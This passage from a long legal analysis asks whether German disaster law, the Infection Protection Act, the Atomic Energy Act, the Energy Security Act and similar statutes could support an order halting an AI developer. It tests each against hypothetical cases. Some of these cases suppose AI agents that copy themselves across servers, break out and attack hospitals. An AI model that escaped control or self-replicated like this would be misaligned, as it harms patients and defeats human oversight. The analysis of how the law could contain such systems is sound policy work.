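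This rule would be even harder to follow in an AI incident than in a hijacking. AI agents can copy themselves to new machines in minutes, and the damage would rarely stay within one Land. The defence minister could ready the troops and prepare the other ministers' papers, but could not authorise the deployment alone.

### What parliament did about drones

Germany has recently had to fit a new technology, drones, into these rules. As sightings of illegal drones over power plants and military sites increased, the Federation and the Länder began to add specific powers against them to their laws. *Zwischen Luftverkehr und Gefahrenabwehr* (Thiel and Probst, 2025) examines the legislative competence for these changes. In December 2025, the federal government sent parliament its own proposal, the *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2025).

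Before the bill, the defence minister had to decide personally in a regional disaster, after consulting the interior minister. Now the defence ministry decides as an institution and only has to inform the interior ministry. It can also delegate the decision, for example to the head of the air force. The Court's ruling on the cabinet did not prevent this change, because Article 35(2) does not name the federal body that must decide.

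A new section 15a also lets the armed forces use weapons, jammers and similar means against unmanned aircraft to prevent an especially grave accident. The government gives attacks on large crowds and on gas terminals as examples. It says that force must be the only way to avert the danger, and that the circumstances must indicate that someone intends to use the drone against people or a critical facility.

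According to the interior committee's report on the bill, Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), the Left party considered section 15a plainly unconstitutional because it allowed military force in situations that belong to the police. The Greens said the bill changed almost nothing and let the Federation and the Länder go on passing responsibility to each other. The Bundestag passed the bill on 26 February 2026 and the Bundesrat let it through eight days later, according to the Bundesrat's *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026).

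The Left's objection is weaker than it looks, because section 15a still requires an especially grave accident, a constitutional condition that no statute could remove. The main test of section 15a will be how officers judge a drone when they cannot tell its purpose.

Section 15a matters for a halt order mainly because it shows that parliament had to legislate. Article 35 had allowed troops to help in disasters since 1968, and the Court had accepted the use of military weapons in 2012. Yet in October 2025 the research service concluded that soldiers could not shoot down a drone under the disaster rules until parliament amended the Aviation Security Act. It noted that destroying a drone also affects its owner's property. By the same reasoning, an authority needs a specific provision before it shuts down a company's servers.

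The best reply comes from the same paper. The research service thinks soldiers acting in defence need no such statute, because Article 87a(2) is itself a sufficient basis, even without a declared state of defence. But that applies only to a threat from abroad, as a rule from a foreign state, and the cases here involve no such attacker.

The Länder have made similar changes for their police. Bavaria adopted a law on protection against drone overflights in December 2025, and in April 2026 the Landtag Brandenburg (2026) passed a provision on unmanned vehicles on land, in the air or on water. Brandenburg's police may use technical means against the vehicle, its control unit or its control link if other ways of averting the danger would be hopeless or much harder. The provision would cover a drone that an AI agent was flying, but not an agent that merely runs on a rented server, because software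 alone is not an unmanned vehicle system.

### The Anhalt-Bitterfeld cyberattack

A Land or district can declare a disaster under its own law, without using Article 35. Anhalt-Bitterfeld, a district of about 157,000 people in Saxony-Anhalt, made the first such declaration over a cyberattack on 9 July 2021. Attackers had infected the district administration's computers with ransomware, which encrypts files so that its operators can demand money for the key. The administration had to take its network offline and could not pay social benefits or register cars.

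The declaration put the response under a single command and made it easier to bring in outside specialists. The Federal Office for Information Security sent experts, and the armed forces sent IT specialists to help rebuild the systems. The soldiers came as technical helpers under Article 35(1), so they had no power to give orders to anyone outside the administration. The district refused to pay the ransom, and the attackers published some of the data they had stolen. The state of disaster lasted until the end of January 2022.

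The help was valuable, but all of it went to the victim. Declaring a disaster gave the district no authority over the attackers, and criminal investigators remained responsible for tracing them. If the attack had come through a rented server in Leipzig, the district would have had to ask the police in Saxony to deal with the hosting company, and the police would have needed a provision in Saxony's own law to do so.

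A district's inability to pay benefits for weeks, as in this case, can meet a Land statute's definition of a disaster, but it would hardly amount to the catastrophic event that the Federal Constitutional Court requires before soldiers may use military weapons.

### What disaster-protection acts allow

Each Land has a disaster-protection act with its own definition. North Rhine-Westphalia's act, as quoted by Verfassungsblog, defines a disaster as a damaging event that threatens the life, health or vital supplies of numerous people, or important property, on an unusual scale. Countering the threat effectively must also require the authorities to act under unified command. The definition does not depend on the cause, so damage caused by an AI system could qualify, just as flood damage could. Declaring a disaster mainly changes the chain of command. In Bavaria, for example, the Land government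 or its interior ministry can take over from the districts, as it did across the whole Land in spring 2020.

Unlike Article 35, these acts give officials some powers over private persons. Saxony-Anhalt's act (Katastrophenschutzgesetz) is typical. The disaster authority, usually the district, may use privately owned vehicles, equipment and buildings, clear or close off the affected area, and require people to help. People who have to give up property for the common good can claim compensation.

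Such powers are suited to tasks like requisitioning a farmer's tractor to move sandbags. They would also be useful after a cyberattack. If a region's hospitals lost their records, the authority could plausibly require a nearby data centre to lend servers for the recovery. If this interrupted a training run, the interruption would be only a side effect, as under the defence statutes.

The acts cover private owners mainly as people whose resources the authority needs. Powers against whoever is causing the danger come largely from police law and special statutes, such as those on chemical plants. In Case A, an order to clear the area would get the engineers out of the building, but the computers would keep running.

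In Case C, an official could try to use the power over equipment to requisition the rented servers and switch them off. This is the most promising argument in disaster law, because the servers are in Germany and taking them over would help to end the disaster. It would probably fail, as it would under the defence statutes, because the authority would be taking the servers only to switch them off, not to use them. If a Land's act also broadly allows "necessary measures", that clause might support a brief disconnection while hospitals were failing, but under the essential-matters doctrine it could hardly support a lasting ban on a developer's work.

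### Verdict on the three cases

In Case A neither set of rules applies. An unreleased model that has harmed nobody does not put the existence of the state in imminent danger, and catastrophe from a training run is too uncertain for the run to count as an especially grave accident. The answer would change if the developer's own tests showed that the model was already breaking out and attacking hospitals, but the facts would then resemble Case C.

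In Case B, a model that people use from abroad could contribute to a real disaster in Germany. German authorities could then pool police, bring in soldiers and protect the victims. None of this would oblige the US company to switch off the service, and officers would need a power from another statute to require a German business partner to cut off access.

Disaster assistance would be of some use only in Case C. The affected Land could request the Federal Police early and, if the damage became catastrophic, the armed forces. If the damage crossed Land borders, the full cabinet could send federal forces without a request. The police would then have more staff and better technical advice at the hosting company, but the order to disconnect the servers would still need a basis in police law or another ordinary statute.

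## How the Infection Protection Act filled the gap in the pandemic

In March 2020, German officials closed restaurants, hotels, schools and most shops across the country without a declaration of constitutional emergency. They relied on the Infection Protection Act (Infektionsschutzgesetz), an ordinary federal statute that had attracted little attention since parliament passed it in 2000. An official who has found no power over AI developers in the emergency articles will find this precedent somewhat encouraging, because a few lines of ordinary law were enough to shut down much of the economy.

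Bavaria declared a disaster on 16 March 2020. But the Venice Commission's *Observatory on emergency situations*, a survey by the Council of Europe's constitutional law advisers, describes such declarations as merely symbolic, because the measures rested on the Infection Protection Act and Land statutes.

### The power to close: sections 28 and 32

The central provision is section 28(1). In the April 2021 text of the *Gesetz zur Verhütung und Bekämpfung von Infektionskrankheiten beim Menschen* (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, 2000), it applies once the authority finds people who are sick, possibly sick or possibly infectious. The authority can then decide how to act, but it must take "die notwendigen Schutzmaßnahmen" (the necessary protective measures) as far and as long as preventing the spread of the disease requires them.

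The authorities could close restaurants in 2020 even though most of the owners were healthy, because of a 2012 ruling by the Federal Administrative Court, Germany's highest administrative court. In a case about barring possibly infectious people from a school, the court held that section 28 does not limit protective measures to people whom the authority has identified as sick or infectious, according to Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages' *§ 28 Infektionsschutzgesetz als Rechtsgrundlage für Schutzmaßnahmen bei übertragbaren Krankheiten*. The law professor Anna Katharina Mangold still considers the clause a poor fit, arguing in Verfassungsblog's *Germany and COVID-19* (2021) that parliament designed it for individual measures against infectious people, not for restrictions on the whole population.

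Section 28 lets the competent authority, usually a city or district, issue an order to one person or a general order to everyone in its area. Section 32 lets each Land government impose the same kinds of measures across the whole Land by regulation. Challenging an order under section 28 does not suspend it, so a restaurant had to stay closed while its owner sued.

Neither section lets the Federal Government close anything. The closures became nationwide because the chancellor and the heads of the Land governments met every few weeks, agreed on measures and left each Land to write them into its own regulation. These agreements had no legal force, and the Venice Commission notes that the Länder carried them out differently and at different speeds. In March 2021, the group agreed on two extra days of rest over Easter. Nobody had checked whether this was legally possible, and Chancellor Merkel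 withdrew the plan a day later with an apology. If the chancellor and all sixteen Land governments agreed to stop a training run, they would still need a statute like the Infection Protection Act to carry it out.

### Section 5 and the argument over rule by decree

On 25 March 2020 the Bundestag added a new section 5 to the act and declared an "epidemic situation of national significance" under it. (The Venice Commission gives 27 March, the date of the amending act.) The Land governments had already started closing shops under section 28, and until November 2020 their power to do so did not depend on the declaration.

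The declaration gave the federal health ministry temporary powers. The ministry could make regulations without the Bundesrat's consent to secure supplies of medicines, vaccines, medical devices and protective equipment, and it could grant exceptions to the statutes on those products. It could also order manufacturers of those products to keep a production site open, convert it or close it, subject to rules on compensation.

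That last power comes closest to a halt order. Software can count as a medical device, so the wording could cover an AI company with a certified diagnostic product. But the ministry may use the power only to secure the supply of such products during an epidemic, and closing the company's data centre because its main model is dangerous would serve a different purpose.

Critics of section 5 relied on the limits that Article 80(1) of the Basic Law places on ministerial regulations. Mangold reports the objection that the ministry could deviate from acts of parliament, and even change their requirements, without adequate limits. The first version also did not define an epidemic situation. The constitutional lawyer Christoph Möllers described the amendment as parliament disempowering itself, and others saw a return to the government by decree that the drafters of the Basic Law had wanted to end.

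Its defenders answered that the delegation had clear limits, because only the Bundestag could activate the powers, it could end them at any time, and they concerned the health system rather than life in general. The ministry's regulations were also due to expire by 31 March 2021. Parliament met some of the criticism in November 2020 by adding a definition of the epidemic situation. The definition requires a serious danger to public health throughout Germany, either because the World Health Organization has declared an international emergency and the disease threatens to enter the country, or because the disease is spreading or threatens to spread across several Länder. By April 2021 the act also provided that the declaration would lapse unless the Bundestag renewed it every three months.

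The comparison with Weimar is exaggerated, since the president under Article 48 needed no statute and could revoke basic rights. It is harder to answer the narrower objection that parliament has not really fixed the scope of a power if it lets a minister choose which statutory rules to set aside. An expiry date only limits how long the minister keeps that power.

### From a general clause to a list of measures

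German lawyers call a provision like section 28(1) a general clause because it authorises whatever measures are necessary instead of naming them. Under the essential-matters doctrine, such a clause would normally be a doubtful basis for closing businesses nationwide. Courts accepted it in spring 2020 mainly because there was no time to write a better one. The Federal Administrative Court had already explained in 2012 that parliament cannot know in advance which measures a new outbreak will require.

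Masks show why this argument was reasonable. *Dealing with Uncertainties in the Pandemic* recounts that it was unclear at first whether compulsory masks would help, and that they later became a central measure. A detailed list of measures written in January 2020 would probably have left them out.

The argument loses force as knowledge grows. By autumn 2020 the Länder had used much the same measures for half a year, so parliament could describe them as well as any ministry could. Legal scholars increasingly objected that the clause no longer supported such deep interference with basic rights. Some courts agreed, including the Bavarian Higher Administrative Court, which voiced serious doubts in October. But the courts were more hesitant than later accounts suggest. Mangold found that through the summer and autumn they remained very reluctant to set measures aside for lack of a proper legal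 basis.

Parliament added section 28a in November 2020. It lists 17 measures that the authorities could take against COVID-19 while an epidemic situation existed, from distancing and masks to "Schließung oder Beschränkung von Betrieben" (closing or restricting businesses). It also sets some conditions:

- Land governments had to give reasons for their regulations and limit them in time, normally to four weeks, with the option of renewal.
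- Authorities had to take social and economic effects into account, as far as this was compatible with containing the disease.
- Broad measures were due above 35 new infections per 100,000 inhabitants in seven days, and comprehensive ones above 50.
- Bans on assemblies and religious gatherings, curfews and bans on visiting relatives in care homes were lawful only if containment would otherwise be in serious danger.

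Business closures are missing from the last item, so parliament allowed them on easier terms than a ban on demonstrations.

The public health lawyer Andrea Kießling and other experts told the Bundestag that section 28a merely approved what the executive had already been doing and did not properly define when each measure was allowed. Police acts, by contrast, usually set separate conditions for each serious measure, such as an immediate danger before officers may search a flat. *Dealing with Uncertainties in the Pandemic* defends section 28a's list of measures because parliament may choose how to draft its laws and had at least made clear which measures it considered permissible. The critics seem to be right about the drafting on business closures, because the section does not specify which businesses should close first or what a closed business could do to reopen. But administrative courts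 generally accepted the list, which suggests that a future AI statute could survive with moderate detail if it expressly named the halt order.

A specific provision also limits the authorities. In 2021 the Bundestag's research service examined whether officials could return to the general clause once the epidemic situation ended and section 28a no longer applied. *Dealing with Uncertainties in the Pandemic* argues that they could not readily do so. Otherwise, they could avoid every condition parliament had attached to section 28a's list.

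### The federal emergency brake

In early March 2021 the heads of government loosened the restrictions and began using a threshold of 100 infections, although section 28a still specified 35 and 50. Mangold called it deeply worrying that the executive was freeing itself from limits set by parliament. In April parliament made the decision itself by passing section 28b, the federal emergency brake (Bundesnotbremse).

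The brake applied without an official having to issue an order. When a district's seven-day count of new infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 inhabitants for three days in a row, the restrictions took effect there two days later. Restaurants could sell only takeaway food and deliveries, theatres and gyms closed, and people had to stay at home from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. unless they had a good reason to go out, though they could exercise alone until midnight. Many shops could still admit customers by appointment until the figure passed 150. Schools had to stop teaching in person above 165. The restrictions ended two days after the district had stayed below 100 for five working days in a row, and section 28b expired at the end of June 2021. The Federal Government could add rules by regulation, but only if both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat consented, which was a much stricter limit than section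 5 set.

*Dealing with Uncertainties in the Pandemic* accepts incidence thresholds in principle but considers section 28b too unclear to be constitutional, because citizens had to check the website of the Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health institute, to find out which rules applied to them. This objection overlooks that section 28b required the Land authorities to announce the days from which the restrictions applied. The more important drawback was that a restaurant owner could no longer challenge the closure by asking the Land's higher administrative court to annul a regulation, because the closure was now imposed by an act of parliament, which only the Federal Constitutional Court can strike down.

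### How the courts handled uncertainty

By 2 March 2021 the legal database Juris contained 3,736 decisions mentioning the pandemic, 2,660 of them from administrative courts or the Federal Constitutional Court. As Mangold explains, most if not all of these decisions concerned interim relief. In such proceedings the court weighs the harm of suspending a measure that later turns out to be lawful against the harm of leaving an unlawful one in force, without fully examining the case. With lives at stake, this test usually favoured the government.

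The exceptions mostly involved blanket bans. In April 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court objected to prohibitions on all assemblies and religious services because organisers could have followed a hygiene plan instead. Arguments about unequal treatment rarely brought lasting relief. In March 2021 the Higher Administrative Court of North Rhine-Westphalia suspended limits on retailers because the Land had favoured bookshops and garden centres without a good reason. The Land promptly issued a new regulation that extended the limits to those shops. A developer that complains that a rival may continue its work might likewise win its case and see the authority halt both companies.

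The Federal Constitutional Court gave its first full answer on 19 November 2021, when it upheld the emergency brake's curfews and contact restrictions in one decision and its school closures in another. The Court said that scientific uncertainty must not simply count against the people whose rights a statute restricts. But if a statute protects interests as weighty as life and health, and parliament can get only a limited picture of the facts, the Court merely asks whether parliament's forecast was tenable. It found that it was, partly because parliament had relied on the Robert Koch Institute and heard experts. This leeway shrinks the longer a restriction is in force, because parliament must use that time to learn more about its effects.

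These decisions went less far on delegation, because parliament had imposed the curfew itself. The Court accepted that a statute may restrict personal freedom directly, without an official applying it to each case. It did not have to settle the older dispute over section 5. In March 2022 three judges of the Court also rejected a restaurant owner's complaint, so the approach covers business closures too.

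In November 2022 the Federal Administrative Court, Germany's highest administrative court, ruled that sections 28 and 32 together had been a sufficient basis for Land governments to issue the regulations of the first lockdown in spring 2020, since parliament could not have been expected to foresee the pandemic and specify the measures beforehand. It therefore upheld Saxony's contact restrictions and its closure of restaurants and sports facilities. It also allowed Land governments some room for judgement where the science was uncertain, provided that their forecast was plausible. In May 2023 the Court held that the general clause had still been a sufficient basis for closing restaurants at the beginning of November 2020, shortly before section 28a entered into force. The Court therefore never found that the clause had stopped being sufficient, despite the doubts raised in 2020.

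Bavaria lost the case, however. Its regulation of March 2020 had forbidden people to leave home without a valid reason, and sitting alone on a park bench did not count as one. The Federal Administrative Court found the ban disproportionate because it added too little to ordinary contact restrictions to justify such a severe interference.

These rulings strengthen Kaiser's 2020 argument that proportionality is a weak test in a crisis because courts defer to the executive. Mangold's account is slightly different. She writes that judges avoided the final weighing of life against liberty but did examine whether a milder measure was available. Both descriptions fit the decisions. Claimants tended to win when they could point to an obvious alternative, such as a hygiene plan, and to lose when the dispute was about how well a measure worked. The Bavarian ruling also supports Kaiser because it came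 more than two years after the lockdown it ruled against.

The emergency-brake decisions support a halt imposed by parliament more than one ordered by an official. In them, the Federal Constitutional Court gave leeway to a legislature that had heard experts and voted on a general rule. An official who orders one company to stop, based on evidence about one model, cannot claim the same leeway.

### Compensation for closed businesses

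Section 56 of the Infection Protection Act mainly compensates people whom the authorities bar from work or isolate because they are or may be infectious, and section 65 covers losses from certain preventive measures. In March 2022 the Federal Court of Justice, the highest civil court, had to decide whether the owner of a hotel and restaurant in Brandenburg could claim compensation for having to close in spring 2020. He had not been ill, and there had been no outbreak on his premises.

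The court dismissed his claim. Neither section covered him, and the judges refused to extend them by analogy because parliament had deliberately limited compensation to particular groups. They also rejected a claim under the unwritten rules on compensation for lawful state action that imposes a special sacrifice on an owner. Those rules deal with individual cases, and the court considered it parliament's job to distribute the costs of a pandemic, for example through aid programmes. In May 2023 it dismissed a similar claim by a hairdresser in Baden-Württemberg who had closed for about six weeks. Given the length of the closure and the state aid available, the court found it proportionate even without a statutory right to compensation.

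These judgments are only a limited guide to whether a halted AI developer could claim compensation. The pandemic closures hit whole industries at once, whereas a halt order would single out one company, which comes closer to a special sacrifice. But a company that caused the danger can rarely expect the state to pay for stopping it. The hosting firm in Case C has the best prospects of compensation, because it may have done nothing wrong and still have to disconnect its customers' servers.

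### Can a self-copying program be a pathogen?

Section 2 of the Infection Protection Act defines a pathogen as an agent that can cause an infection or communicable disease in humans. The agent can be one capable of reproducing, such as a virus, bacterium, fungus or parasite, or another transmissible biological agent. An infection occurs when a pathogen enters the human body and then develops or multiplies there. A communicable disease is one caused by pathogens or their toxic products. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's 2023 consolidated text contains the same definitions.

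The AI agents in Case C do not multiply inside anyone's body, although in everyday language an AI agent that copies itself from server to server is an agent capable of reproducing, and people have called malicious programs viruses for decades. If the agents disabled a hospital's ventilators and patients died, the deaths would not result from a communicable disease. The phrase "another biological agent" also shows that parliament had living or at least biological things in mind.

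An official might concede this and propose to apply section 28 by analogy. Courts reasoning by analogy apply a rule to a case outside its wording when parliament left the gap unintentionally and the two cases are alike in the relevant respects. A virus and an escaped AI agent are alike in that both can spread exponentially, cross Land borders and do more damage with every day of delay. German courts regularly fill gaps in private law by analogy.

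Courts cannot use analogy to create a power to interfere with rights. The reservation of statute requires parliament to authorise the interference, and an analogy is needed only where parliament has not done so. For criminal punishment, the ban on analogy follows from Article 103(2) of the Basic Law, which requires a law to define an offence before anyone commits it. For administrative orders, it rests on the reservation of statute alone, and some scholars would allow exceptions where parliament's intention is unmistakable. Even on their view, the Infection Protection Act could not be extended to AI by analogy, because nothing suggests that parliament meant an act on human disease to cover software and left it out by mistake. The Federal Court of Justice rejected the hotel owner's analogy on similar grounds, even though he was asking for a benefit and not for a power to interfere with rights.

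The 2012 ruling on section 28 does not help the official either. The Federal Administrative Court allowed measures against people not known to be infectious by interpreting the words "necessary protective measures", which can easily cover such measures. Interpretation cannot go beyond the wording of a provision, and "communicable disease" cannot be read to include a break-in at a power company.

### An outbreak that AI helped to cause

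The act would apply in full if someone used an AI model to design a pathogen and released it. Its definitions do not depend on where a pathogen comes from, so officials could trace contacts, isolate patients and close restaurants, as they would in a natural outbreak. But shutting down the model would not cure patients or stop people infecting one another, so it could hardly count under section 28 as a measure to prevent the disease from spreading.

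Section 16(1) gives the official a better argument. It applies before anyone falls ill, as soon as the authority finds facts that may lead to a communicable disease or has reason to assume they exist. The authority must then take the measures necessary to avert the resulting dangers. The official could describe the existence of a model that explains to amateurs how to make a virus more contagious as such a fact, and the section does not list who the measures may be directed at.

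Three features of the act count against this reading. First, the powers that accompany section 16 are a health inspector's powers to enter premises, take samples and check records. Second, the neighbouring section 17 deals with contaminated objects and animals that carry disease. Third, the act has separate rules, beginning with section 44, for people who work with pathogens, which suggests that parliament wanted to control the handling of dangerous organisms and did not consider the supply of knowledge. The essential-matters doctrine also counts against it, because a clause written for contaminated wells and infected kitchens is a weak legal basis for closing a frontier developer.

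Section 16 might still work in a narrow situation. If investigators had evidence that a particular person in Germany was using a model to prepare a pathogen, the health authority could plausibly order a German provider to block that person's account. The measure would be closely linked to a specific outbreak and would place only a small burden on the provider. The authority could not use the same evidence to make the provider withdraw the model from everyone. In Case B the company is in the United States, so even an order to block one account would be hard to enforce.

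An AI company that runs its own biology laboratory needs a permit to work with pathogens, and the authority can withdraw it under section 48. The company would then have to stop the experiments, but it could continue training its model.

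## Statutes that have stopped a technology or taken over a company

German authorities have used other ordinary statutes against companies at short notice. In March 2011 they ordered the country's oldest nuclear reactors offline within days of the Fukushima accident, and in September 2022 they took control of the German subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft. A court later found the orders for two of the reactors unlawful, but Rosneft's court challenge failed.

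### The nuclear moratorium of 2011

A tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011. Within four days, the Federal Government decided to take the oldest German reactors offline for three months while experts reviewed the safety of every plant. This became known as the nuclear moratorium.

Sources disagree on how many reactors the shutdown covered. World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful* counts eight that started operating in or before 1980, while the environmental research institute Öko-Institut (2011) counts seven. Seven is correct for that age group. The eighth reactor, Krümmel, is newer and had been offline since 2007. Brunsbüttel, one of the seven, had also been offline since 2007, according to a paper by the Bundestag's research service, and Biblis B had been down for maintenance since February. The authorities therefore switched off only five running reactors.

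Section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act (Atomgesetz) explicitly allows the supervisory authority, among other measures, to order an operator to stop a plant temporarily. The authority may act if a condition breaches the act or the plant's licence, or if it may endanger life, health or property through radiation. The operators had valid licences and nobody accused them of a breach, so the government relied on the danger ground. It argued that Fukushima made it necessary to reassess the remaining risks, and that a suspicion of danger was enough for a temporary stop.

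Öko-Institut considered the orders probably unlawful, even though it grew out of the anti-nuclear movement. In its view, an authority must carry out a full assessment before it can claim even a suspicion of danger, and nobody had done this for any of the seven reactors.

The Länder supervise nuclear plants on behalf of the Federation, which can instruct them. On 16 March the federal environment ministry wrote to the Länder about carrying out the shutdowns. Two days later Hesse's environment ministry ordered the energy company RWE to shut down Biblis A for three months and forbade it to restart Biblis B during that time. Hesse's parliament, the Hessischer Landtag, later held an inquiry. Its report, *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1* (2016), recorded that the ministry's own specialists had raised legal concerns and that the final order contained no separate safety reasoning.

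RWE sued on 1 April. When the orders expired in June, it asked the court to declare that they had been unlawful, because it wanted to claim damages. On 27 February 2013, the Hesse Higher Administrative Court ruled that they were unlawful on two grounds, each sufficient by itself. First, the ministry had not given RWE a proper hearing before acting. Second, the orders were wrong in substance because the conditions of section 19(3) were not met, the ministry had not exercised its discretion properly, and the shutdown was disproportionate.

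Hesse asked the Federal Administrative Court for leave to appeal, and the court refused on 20 December 2013. World Nuclear News reported that the refusal backed up the 2013 judgment, but according to the Hessischer Landtag the judges dealt only with the missing hearing, because that ground was enough to sustain it. No federal court has therefore confirmed the stricter view of danger. An official could still argue that a suspicion is enough, but that argument has already failed in Hesse.

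The official in Case A might face a similar problem. Suppose a rival's model has just caused serious harm abroad and the minister wants to stop comparable training runs in Germany. The accident abroad does not prove that the German model is dangerous, just as a tsunami in Japan did not prove that a reactor on the Rhine was. The inference may be stronger for AI, because two models trained by similar methods can share a fault wherever they run. But somebody has to compare them and record the result before the order is issued. Unlike the official in Case A, Hesse also had a statute that named the measure it wanted to take.

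### What the moratorium cost

RWE's lawsuit suspended the order for Biblis A because Hesse had not ordered immediate enforcement, but the company left the reactor off anyway. The unlawful orders lasted long enough for parliament to replace them with an amendment to the Atomic Energy Act, which entered into force on 6 August 2011. Neither Biblis reactor ever produced electricity again. A frontier AI developer racing its competitors might instead restart as soon as it could.

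In August 2014 RWE sued Hesse and the Federation for about 235 million euros in the regional court in Essen. Two other operators, EnBW and E.ON, brought similar claims over their reactors. The regional courts in Bonn and Hanover dismissed those claims in 2016, mainly because the companies had not challenged the shutdown orders when they received them. RWE had challenged its order and had a better case, but it dropped its claim when the operators and the Federal Government reached a settlement on who would pay for nuclear waste. The state paid no court-ordered damages for the moratorium, in large part because the other operators had not challenged their orders and because of the waste settlement. An official who issued an order with the same defects against an AI developer could not count on the same outcome.

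### The trusteeship over Rosneft's subsidiaries

Rosneft's two German subsidiaries held almost 12 percent of the country's oil-refining capacity, including a large share of the refinery at Schwedt, which supplies north-eastern Germany and Berlin's airport. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, banks, insurers and other partners began to avoid the subsidiaries, even where sanctions did not require it.

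In May 2022 parliament added section 17 to the Energy Security Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Gesetz zur Sicherung der Energieversorgung*, 1974). Under this section, the economics ministry may place a company that operates critical energy infrastructure under trusteeship if there is a concrete danger that the company will otherwise stop fulfilling its role in the energy supply, and if this threatens the security of that supply. Each order can last up to six months, and the ministry can renew it.

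The ministry used this power on 14 September 2022 to transfer the shareholders' voting rights to the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which also supervises much of the AI market. Rosneft kept its shares, but the agency, as trustee, could dismiss the managers, give them instructions and veto their decisions about company assets.

The two shareholders, one in Moscow and one in Luxembourg, sued. Under the Energy Security Act, such cases go straight to the Federal Administrative Court, so they had a final judgment after five months, whereas RWE waited almost two years for its first judgment. The court heard five witnesses and dismissed the claim on 14 March 2023 (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, *Anordnung der Treuhandverwaltung über inländische Tochterunternehmen des Rosneft-Konzerns*).

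As in Hesse, the ministry had not held a proper hearing. It had talked to the subsidiaries for months, but the court did not accept this as a substitute because the shareholders had not taken part and nobody had announced a specific order. The ministry still won on this point, because the Russian parent, if warned, might have emptied the subsidiaries within days, so even a very short hearing could have defeated the order's purpose. The ministry had received reports that staff had been paid three months' wages in advance and that the parent wanted up to half a year's advance payments for oil, about 1.8 billion euros. It had also set out its reasons for skipping the hearing in a detailed note dated 1 September.

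An AI developer could likewise use the time a hearing gives it to copy its model to servers abroad. An official who skips the hearing for this reason needs some evidence that the developer is likely to copy the model, because the court applies a strict test to such decisions.

The Bundesverwaltungsgericht was more generous about the danger itself. The graver the possible harm, the less likely it has to be. Because energy supply matters so much, the court required only a low probability, although a mere possibility was not enough. It took this sliding scale from the general law on averting dangers, so the scale is useful well beyond energy. But the ministry had far better evidence than Hesse had in 2011. Russia had just stopped gas deliveries through one pipeline and interrupted oil deliveries through a branch of another, and the subsidiaries had not prepared adequately for losing Russian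 oil.

The judgment also helps the US developer in Case B. The Moscow shareholder could not rely on German basic rights, but the court let it sue, explaining that the rule of law entitles anyone with legal rights, wherever they are based, to resist unlawful interference. The US developer could therefore challenge an order that cut into its legal rights in Germany and argue that the order had no statutory basis.

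The six-month limit was one reason the court considered the trusteeship proportionate, but it did not determine how long the state stayed in control, because the government kept renewing the trusteeship. The last of these orders was due to run until 10 March 2026 (Volksstimme, *Treuhandverwaltung für Rosneft Deutschland verlängert*). Before then, the government replaced it with a trusteeship under a new section 6a of the Foreign Trade Act. According to wallstreet-online's *Regierung ordnet Treuhandverwaltung über Rosneft-Töchter neu an*, this was meant to keep the subsidiaries from falling under EU sanctions themselves. The new trusteeship has no end date, and Rosneft's lawsuit against it was on hold in October 2026 (*Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt*, 2026).

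Section 17 could not support a halt order against an AI developer, because it covers only energy companies and obliges the trustee to keep the business going. If a developer owned a power station large enough to count as critical infrastructure, the agency might take over the company to keep the electricity flowing, but it could not use that control to end a training run that had no effect on the power supply.

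Trusteeship has one clear advantage over separate orders as a model for a future AI statute, though. The ministry could have issued separate orders on oil contracts and pipeline work, but the court noted that the ministry knew too little about the business to target them well and would have had to enforce each one. Managers still loyal to the parent company could also have undermined the orders. An authority that ordered a developer to stop one training run would have the same difficulty if the developer could continue it under another name.

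### Using a power for the wrong purpose

An authority can meet every written condition of a statute and still act unlawfully. Section 40 of the Administrative Procedure Act (Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz) requires it to use its discretion for the purpose for which parliament granted the power. If it pursues a different aim, it abuses its discretion and a court can annul the order.

This was one of the main arguments against the Rosneft order. The shareholders claimed that the government wanted to ban Russian oil imports, which would have needed a separate statutory basis, and had used the trusteeship to hide that aim. They had some evidence. In May 2022 the government had declared that it would give up Russian pipeline oil from the following year, and in December the trustee told the subsidiaries to stop buying it. In March an official had used the word "Narrativ" ("narrative") in an email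 about possible grounds for acting.

The court began with the reasons in the order and then checked them against the ministry's files and the witnesses' evidence. Later events counted only if they showed that an improper purpose had already been decisive when the ministry acted. The files helped the government because they showed that officials had discussed, two months before the declaration on oil, a trusteeship as a way of stabilising the companies. The order followed months later, after the reports of money leaving the subsidiaries. The court read "Narrativ" as an informal label for an idea that nobody had yet examined.

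An official who decides to stop an AI developer and then searches for a convenient statute would leave a very different file. The first emails would be about the model, and the generators or the electricity supply would come up only after the lawyers had started looking for a legal power to use. The official may still act on a genuine breach of another statute, even if colleagues are worried about the model and welcome the order's side effects. But the breach must justify the order on its own, and the authority should treat the developer as it would any other company in the same position.

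### Genetic engineering

The Genetic Engineering Act (Gentechnikgesetz) protects people, animals, plants and the environment from the harmful effects of genetic engineering. Section 26 lets the competent Land authority prohibit genetic engineering work, wholly or partly, for example if the operator lacks a required permit or its safety measures are no longer adequate. Under section 20, the authority can also suspend a permitted activity that no longer meets the conditions for continuing, until the operator proves that it meets them again. This would be a good rule for an AI statute, because it puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the evidence.

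The act covers work with organisms, meaning biological units that can reproduce or transfer genetic material. Using a model to design a virus on a screen does not create an organism, so the act does not cover it. If a developer let its model control an automated laboratory, the authority could shut the laboratory or require the company to disconnect the model from the equipment. Because the authority's power concerns organisms rather than software, the training run could continue, as it could after the loss of a pathogen permit, unless it made the laboratory work unsafe.

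The history of the Genetic Engineering Act contains a bolder argument for stopping AI. In November 1989 the Hesse Higher Administrative Court, which later decided the Biblis case, blocked a plant where the chemical company Hoechst wanted to make insulin with genetically modified bacteria. The court reasoned that the state's duty to protect life made such plants unlawful until parliament expressly allowed them. Parliament passed the act the next year. If the same reasoning applied to frontier AI, training a model would be unlawful until parliament passed a statute allowing it, and officials might be able to stop a developer without a statute authorizing them to do so.

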